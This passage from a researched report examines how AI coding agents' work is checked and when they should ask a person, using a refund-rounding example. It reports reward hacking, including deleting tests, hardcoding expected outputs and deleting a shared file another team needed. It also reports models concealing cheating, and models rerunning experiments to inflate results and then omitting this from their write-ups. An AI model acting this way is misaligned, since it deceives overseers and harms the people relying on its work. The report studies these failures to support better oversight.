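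The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing work. Some rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which better tests might have revealed. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't measure.

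Failing the tests was much stronger evidence than passing them. In a small sample of failed changes, maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues.

The one-half figure may not hold for today's agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each agent had one attempt and no review comments to respond to, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the jobs were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, and larger changes leave more room for defects that no test covers.

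The result affects how many bad changes are left for the person signing off to find. In the earlier example of 100 changes to the shop's code, 77 passed the tests and five of those were bad. If half of the 77 were unacceptable, the owner would have to find about 38, and would find fewer if the passed tests made the work look finished.

### Satisfying the check without doing the task

An agent can also make a failing test pass without trying to do what the owner wanted, by deleting the test or by adding a line that returns €3.33 whenever the test's order number appears. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while violating its intent.

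Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of the 20 models, at 62.8%. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%.

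Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than faked test results. Faisal lists three kinds: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The scores therefore don't measure the share of passed tests that are fake, but they do suggest that the choice of model greatly affects how far an owner can trust a passed check.

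Cheating also depends on the task and the instructions. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated. An owner who tells an agent to "just get the tests passing" gives it a similar instruction.

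When Vaid's agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Designers should probably remove rejected cheats from any record of past attempts that agents share, as well as marking them as failures.

It is hard to tell how common this is in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users about agents, and a language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. Those shares may understate the problem, because people can report only the cheating they notice, and successful cheating looks like finished work. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't reliable either, since UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating.

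### Locked checks, held-out tests and tests from other people

The most direct remedy is for the harness to run the final check in a separate environment with its own copy of the test files, so that deleting or weakening a test has no effect. A complete ban on editing tests would be too strict, because if an old test expects the faulty €3.3333, the agent has to change it as part of the fix. The owner could allow such edits but have the harness list them separately at sign-off, where they can easily see a changed expectation and may learn from it which rounding rule the agent chose.

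Locking the tests doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer somewhere else. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, examined successful fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found that the model had looked up 63% of them instead of working them out. When Cursor sealed the projects' change history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The fall is much smaller than 63%, which suggests that the model could have solved many of the problems anyway. NIST, the US standards agency, treats looking up an answer as cheating when the information would not be available in the real setting that a test imitates. For the shop, copying a published fix is often sensible, but a high benchmark score may not show that the agent can solve a problem nobody has published a fix for.

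Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, are good at catching code that recognises particular inputs. If the visible test uses three mugs for €10.00, a held-out test might use seven spoons for €20.00, and code that simply returns €3.33 for the mug order will fail it. But each time the agent learns that it has failed a held-out test and tries again, it learns something about the test, so after enough rounds the test is no longer really hidden. A designer therefore has to choose between using these tests as feedback for repairs and saving them for an independent check at the end.

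Held-out tests may also add less than one would expect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared three ways of detecting it, which were held-out tests, a language model that judged the work, and a detector for edited test files. The model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and held-out tests brought only minimal improvement. Code with honest mistakes can fail held-out tests too, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. That matters to a researcher counting cheats but much less to an owner, who wants to stop bad code whatever the reason for it.

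If the same agent, or another model with the same default assumption, writes the held-out test, the test also won't catch a wrong rounding rule. This is the main argument for having someone else write some of the tests. But other people's tests can reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source pull requests can be too strict because they were written to confirm one specific change. A test that expects the refund function to have a certain name will fail a correct solution that uses another, and the agent may then waste time repairing working code.

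Tests of the rounding rule are most valuable when they come from the owner, who doesn't need to write any code. The owner can write "If someone returns all three mugs separately, they should get exactly €10.00 back", and the agent can turn that into a test and check its work against it repeatedly without interrupting the owner again. But writing the sentence takes about as long as answering a clarifying question, and the owner has to think of the case first.

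## Using the model's review of its own work instead of a person

An agent that rereads its work may notice the forgotten email receipts without asking the shop's owner. Such a review can replace a question only if the model can find its own errors, which has proved harder than fixing errors that something else has pointed out.

### Draft, critique, revise, stop

In the basic procedure, the model writes a draft, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and uses the criticism to revise it in response to a third. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the model finds nothing to change. The shop's agent might draft a new refund formula, notice during its review that the email file still has the old one, and correct both. In the next round it finds the code tidy and consistent, so it stops without considering whether the owner wants to round down.

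Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for every step, with at most four rounds. Each critique had to point to particular words or lines and propose a concrete change. GPT-4's scores on four of their seven tasks show how uneven the benefit was. All are percentages, though each task has its own measure:

| Task | First draft | After self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Writing replies in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
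| Fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code run faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The models made these gains by reviewing their own work, without outside feedback. The gains were large where quality is partly a matter of taste, or where a draft had plainly left something out. There was almost no gain in maths, where ChatGPT, an earlier model, gave the critique "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five percentage points, so the models could fix some of their mistakes but seldom found them on their own.

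In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model repeats the whole task instead of editing a draft. After a failed attempt, it writes a note on what went wrong, which the harness adds to the prompt for the next attempt. How failure is detected varies by task. For factual questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one, which a working agent wouldn't have. In a text-based household simulation, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran them.

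Shinn and colleagues separated the effect of the tests from that of the written notes on 50 hard programming problems, using GPT-4:

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% solved | 52% solved |
| Tests | 60% solved | 68% solved |

Reflection without tests made the results worse, apparently because the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Tests without reflection didn't help either, because they exposed errors that the model failed to fix in the next version of the program. Each difference from 60% is only four problems, so the exact figures mean little.

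The reliability of the model's own tests also varied. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on one set of Python problems and 16.3% on another. On the second set, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1% in a single attempt.

In *CRITIC* (2023), the model checks its draft with external tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, revises it using the results, and stops once the output passes the check. Any gain over plain rereading comes from the tools, so the method is closer to tool feedback than to self-reflection.

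### The dispute over self-correction

Several early studies reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. They ran the same kind of review with and without that help, for up to two rounds:

| Model and task | No review | Correct answer decides when to stop | Model decides when to stop |
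|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the correct answer is used to decide when to stop, the loop ends as soon as the model is right, so the review can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even random guessing looks like self-correction under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options. A program that started from GPT-3.5's 75.8% and guessed among the remaining options each time it was wrong would fix half of the errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. An agent fixing refunds has no answer key, so the table's last column is the relevant one.

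Scores fell because the models couldn't reliably judge their own answers. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sounded plausible, and the request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and scores were lower after two rounds in every case.

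They also found that weak first instructions had inflated some earlier gains. On a task that requires many concepts in one text, Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-review raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly at the start and got 81.8% in a single attempt, after which self-review lowered the score to 75.1%. This gives the shop's owner a reason to put known requirements in the original request instead of relying on the agent to discover them during its review.

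The conclusion remained disputed, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) took the opposite position. Some of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of work. A model can improve a correct reply to a customer by making it friendlier, but changing the answer to a correct sum can only do harm. Research described in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) also found that the main weakness was in detecting mistakes, which models of the time missed even in simple, unambiguous cases.

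### What reinforcement learning changed

Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that passed the check. Models trained this way often reconsider a step before giving an answer. Training still uses the answer key that Huang and colleagues objected to, but the finished model runs without it. The percentages from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

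Improvement will probably be greatest on problems whose answers a program can check, because those give the clearest rewards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models on Epoch AI's own office work, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment, which is consistent with this expectation.

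Self-review ought to catch errors like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a small experiment on other models. It set their limit on text length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Asking itself whether its own setup could explain the blank answers might have revealed the problem without a person's help.

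Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard in a later round of tests. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model can bring its own work up to an employer's standard before handing it over.

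These results don't include a repeat of the 2023 comparison, in which the same model answered with and without a review, so they can't show how much of the progress since then comes from better checking and how much from better first drafts. A model's written reasoning can't separate the two either. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents repaired 725 errors, 172 of them without any visible sign that the agent had recognised the error.

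### Predicting failure and reporting it

An agent could save a person's time by recognising which of its outputs are likely to be wrong, even if it couldn't correct every error. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six open models on tasks such as arithmetic, factual questions and working out what a program would print. They recorded which tasks each model failed without tools, then checked whether a simple statistical classifier could predict those failures from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer.

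Given a task the model would fail and one it would solve, the classifier ranked the first as riskier 89–96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own written reasoning was much less useful. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to consider first whether they needed a tool, the models skipped some unnecessary calls but also some necessary ones. One model's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%, though mainly because it said it would call a tool but didn't make a valid call, not because it misjudged its own ability.

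Steering the models with the classifier cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. An agent could perhaps use a similar signal to decide when to ask a person. However, reading the signal requires access to the model's internals, which the owner of a small shop using a commercial agent doesn't have. The tasks also had definite right answers, so the result may not apply to an open choice such as the rounding rule.

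An agent may also recognise a problem and leave it out of its report. In InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to have been copied from earlier ones, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training.

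Both models reported better results than their work justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score higher by chance. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

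Better error detection would not have helped someone who read only those write-ups, because the models had already detected the problem. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the saving. One task and two models are too few to establish how often agents hide problems they have found. A designer can still make such problems harder to hide by having the harness list every run and its result next to the agent's summary at sign-off.

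### How much a self-review has to catch

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the owner has time to examine 20 closely. The agent reviews its work and sends the owner the 20 it ranks as most likely to be wrong. If 12 of those are wrong, eight errors remain among the 80 outputs the owner hasn't examined, or 10%. If only four are wrong, 16 errors remain, or 20%, and the owner would have done about as well by picking 20 outputs at random.

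The other 80 may still go through an ordinary sign-off later. If the owner corrects every error in the 20 doubtful outputs, the number of errors that finally take effect depends on both checks:

| Wrong outputs among the 20 sent | Wrong outputs among the other 80 | Errors that take effect if sign-off catches 80% | Errors that take effect if sign-off catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
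| 12 | 8 (10%) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 16 (20%) | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 20 (25%) | 4.0 | 12.0 |

On average, 4.8 errors get through when a useful self-review is followed by a weak sign-off, compared with 3.2 when a worthless self-review is followed by a good sign-off. The table probably overstates how well the two checks work together, because errors that look fine to the model may also look fine to the owner. The bottom row could also occur, if an agent sent the owner its untidy but correct work and kept back the mistakes it was confident about.

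The owner can't tell whether the agent finds its own errors better than chance by looking only at the outputs it sends for review. An agent that sends 20 of its 100 outputs, 12 of them wrong, has done no better than random selection if 60 of the 100 were wrong. Somebody also has to check a random sample of the outputs the agent considered fine. Twenty checks would find about two errors if 10% of those outputs are wrong and about four if 20% are. Chance could easily hide that difference, so a designer would need a hundred or more checks. These checks have to be done once for each kind of work, and again when the model changes.

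### Errors that the author and the reviewer share

A review catches the most errors when the reviewer's blind spots differ from the author's. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong outputs contain slips, such as a division by zero, and the other ten rest on an assumption that the model makes by default, such as rounding down. If the reviewer catches 80% of the slips but misses the other ten errors because it shares the assumption, 12 errors remain after one review. A second such review leaves an average of 10.4, and further reviews can't bring the total below ten. If each review caught 80% of both kinds of error, four would remain after the first and fewer than one, on average, after the second.

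A model that reviews its own work may rate it too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse. The same concern applies to reviewer models that approve risky actions and to AI code review before sign-off.

Having the model review its work in a fresh context removes one source of shared error. The designer starts a new call to the same model and supplies the owner's request and the finished code, but not the reasoning that led to the code. That reasoning can't influence the reviewer, which may interpret a request such as "fix the rounding" differently. But the reviewer has the same training, so it may well make the same default choice.

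Experiments suggest that having several copies of one model discuss their answers adds little. Huang and colleagues compared a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's maths, with a majority vote among separate answers. With six answers, the debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%. Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from having several attempts rather than from the criticism.

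Code is harder to vote on than a number, because two good solutions rarely match line by line. But comparing separate drafts could still help an agent notice that it has made a choice. If three fresh drafts round down and two round the running total, the disagreement shows that the request can be read in more than one way and gives the agent a specific question to ask the owner. The comparison won't reveal the assumption if all five drafts round down.

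A different model, preferably from another developer, should share fewer habits with the model that did the work, but different models can still fail on the same cases. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) had eight AI set-ups repair corrupted records. When each set-up received its own randomly chosen corruption of a record, the average failure rate was 59.23%, and all eight failed on 4.59% of the records. If their failures had been unrelated, all eight would have failed on at most about 1.5%. When all eight received the same corrupted version, the average failure rate was almost the same, at 59.91%, but the share of records on which all eight failed rose to 6.98%.

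The experiment used artificial records and didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so the size of the rise is uncertain. It still illustrates a risk for the shop, where every reviewer gets the same ambiguous phrase, "fix the rounding", and adding models doesn't make it clearer.

A separate AI reviewer can also approve work too easily. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, changing the reviewer won't fully solve the problem, because Astra's work may appeal to AI reviewers in general. He bases this view on impressions and user reactions, not a controlled test.

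Giving the reviewer tools makes a bigger difference, because they provide information that wasn't in the draft. A search of the shop's files for every refund calculation will find the copy in the email code, even if the author overlooked it. If the reviewer also runs the new code on three mugs returned one at a time, the agent can ask the owner about the missing cent.

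## Recognising the questions only a person can answer

Once the agent has found the missing cent, it has to recognise that it should stop investigating and ask the owner which rounding rule to use. Agents were poor at this in early 2026. Newer agents are much better but still fail to ask many necessary questions.

### Three kinds of gap

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, divide the gaps that call for a person into missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. The refund task could contain all three:

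| Gap | Refund example | What the agent can find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The owner also wants to correct past refunds but hasn't said from what date | Which past refunds had fractions of a cent |
| Ambiguous request | "Fix the rounding" fits three different rules | What each rule would pay out |
| Contradictory instructions | The shop's terms promise a full refund, but a note from the accountant says to round every refund down | That the two conflict |

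The agent should do the work in the last column before it asks, because that makes the question easier to answer. The owner can answer "Should three mugs returned separately add up to €9.99, €10.00 or €10.02?" with less thought than "How should I round?"

An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions by studying the project instead of asking a person. Liu, Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. But an agent that studied the project could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for code that retries the payment. The records show that most timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.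 The user doesn't know this, so the agent would have to find it in the records rather than ask.

Models often fail to do that reading. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the agent could discover every unstated requirement from the project. Eight leading models completed 61–83% of the tasks when the instruction listed all the requirements, but only 3–28% at the first submission when it didn't. In 21 of 100 failures the researchers audited, the agent's own test run had printed the problem and the agent never fixed it, so asking the user more questions wouldn't have helped.

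### HiL-Bench and the Ask-F1 score

HiL-Bench covers the opposite case, in which the answer is nowhere in the project. Trinh and colleagues took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that the agent has to answer by writing an SQL query. They planted 1,131 gaps in these 300 tasks, three to five per task. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

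The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. The tool returns the exact answer if the question targets a listed gap, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started exploring. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

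Trinh and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average stays low if either number is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that uncovered the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

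The April 2026 results show a steep drop when models had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
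| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four only about 14% of the time.

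The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected gaps and asked fewer than two questions per task. In one case, GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that the documentation said did not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two-thirds of them did not address a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting problems than at acting on them. In 8 of 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, instead of asking a question.

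### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one type at a time. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found.

The model's precision, recall and success rate all rose on 30 tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising gaps, but the test was small. The method also needs someone to list every gap in advance, which is possible when the gaps are planted but not in ordinary work.

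The rewards also determine how readily the model asks. Even without the bonus, a question gains points on average if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap, and the bonus lowers that threshold. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions would have to raise the penalty for useless questions.

Newer models have beaten the April scores. Trinh and colleagues added GPT-5.5 to their results, and it solved 29% of all the tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, compared with 24% and 44% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' current leaderboard with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32.

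### SWE-Clar: asking a client before building

HiL-Bench returns short, exact answers, whereas a real client may give a long explanation that the agent misunderstands. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether agents ask questions and whether they understand the replies. It uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and inspects the files. It can ask a client, played by a language model, as many questions as it likes, but only before it starts building.

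From that point, Li and colleagues run the agent twice. In one run it writes the software, and the implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every acceptance test. In the other it answers questions about what the client wants, which produces the clarification score. For a job involving refunds, it might be asked which cancellations qualify. The runs are separate so that the agent can't learn requirements from these questions while writing the software.

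| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Each implementation score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured how much the questions had helped:

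| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap to full information for Luna and 52% for Flash. Much of the remaining gap probably came from questions the agents never asked. Across the nine models, agents typically stopped after the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, though they could have continued. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, 3–6% of the agents' answers about it were wrong and another 2–15% were incomplete.

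### CONTRA: keeping only questions that change the program

Telling agents to ask more would find more of these requirements but also produce more useless questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried to separate the two by checking whether the possible answers to a question lead to different programs. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists candidate questions over several rounds, with two plausible answers for each.
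2. It removes questions that don't concern the program's behaviour and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs, and takes an output as settled if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. It keeps the question only if the two answers produce different settled outputs for at least one input.
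4. It asks the remaining questions one at a time. After each reply, it reconsiders which of the others still need an answer.

In the refund example, programs that round down would refund €3.33 for the second mug and those that round the running total would refund €3.34, so the method would keep the rounding question. It would drop a question about what to name the refund function, because the name doesn't change any refund. Writing three programs for each answer makes it less likely that a bug in one of them will be mistaken for a real difference. But the check depends on the inputs. Both rules give €3.33 for the first mug, so the method would wrongly discard the rounding question if no input included a second return or a price that exposed the difference.

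Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete programming problems and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per problem. The benchmark lists the questions each incomplete problem calls for. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions were on the list, and they covered only 38% of the listed questions. Its F1 score, calculated much like Ask-F1, was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative.

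Asking more of the listed questions doesn't guarantee much better code. With only a prompt to ask when necessary, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of them. CONTRA raised that to 37%, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. GPT-5.5 may have guessed many of the answers correctly, or turned some correct answers into faulty code.

The method also needs a lot of computation, since every candidate that reaches the third step requires six programs and a set of inputs. A variant, CONTRA-Flash, reduces this by first picking the question it would ask next and checking only that one. This cut the number of checks by 66–96%. The F1 score changed by at most 1.8 points for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

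Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that uses the same kind of check after the work is done. In their one demonstration, the coding cost $0.47, and the plugin's report and check added $0.23. The report appeared about 130 seconds after the request. This is a small expense compared with interrupting a person, although a larger project would cost more.

### Before, during or after the work

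The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that a fully informed agent needed. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measured how much an answer helps at each point, not whether the agent would have asked for it.

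The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks are short jobs using online services, and the programming tasks are repairs to real software:

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
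| Goal, programming tasks | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, programming tasks | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tool tasks, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it halfway through brought almost no benefit. Delay mattered less in programming, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their summary that an answer in the second half of a run is worse than no answer, but their programming results contradict this, since even answers given 90% of the way through helped with both kinds of gap. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

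Late answers also waste work. In a set of simulated office tasks, when the answer came 10% of the way through, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the steps already taken. When it came 90% of the way through, such an agent would have skipped 22% of them.

When agents decided for themselves when to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better moments.

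Li and colleagues found a stronger reason to ask before coding. When they let agents go on questioning the client while writing the software, GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' understanding, so old assumptions got mixed up with current requirements. Stronger models might cope better, but Li and colleagues didn't test any this way.

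This is consistent with HiL-Bench, where agents missed most gaps until they had explored the database, because an agent can explore before it starts building. The agents in SWE-Clar could also inspect the files before they asked. For the refunds, the agent should read the code, reproduce the error and compare the rules before it asks anything, and it should ask before it changes the formula. It can then keep later interruptions for gaps that only become visible during the building work.

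Asking several questions together interrupts the owner less often, but each question has to be easy to answer separately. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested what happens when a person replies to an agent with a plain "yes". That reply settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time, but was far less reliable when the agent had combined a request for permission with one for information. For example, if an agent asks "May I deploy this, and should refunds round down or follow the running total?", a "yes" might permit the deployment, but it leaves the rounding rule undecided.

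Saving all the questions for the end avoids interruptions, but it is risky when one task builds on another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents long series of requests and found that agents failed the next request far more often when the existing work rested on a wrong assumption. Once the error was repaired, the work was as reliable as if it had never been wrong. An owner who plans to ask for a monthly refund report next should therefore settle the rounding rule first.

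### Proceeding on a stated assumption

An agent can also choose the most likely answer, write it down and carry on. The refund agent might leave this note: "I rounded the running total, so three separate returns add up to exactly €10.00. Rounding each refund down would give €9.99." The owner can then object at sign-off. In the ask-or-proceed formula, a clear note increases d, the chance that sign-off catches a wrong guess, if the owner reads it.

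The note is more useful if the agent records what depends on the assumption. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, has to list its interpretation of a problem before it starts, and each later step refers to the assumptions it uses. If the refund agent did the same and the owner rejected its rule, the agent could go straight to the code, tests and email text that relied on it.

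Models differ in how readily they disclose their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled in missing information without saying so. In the paper's example, a traveller who relies on public transport books a hotel before discovering that the agent's plan requires a car.

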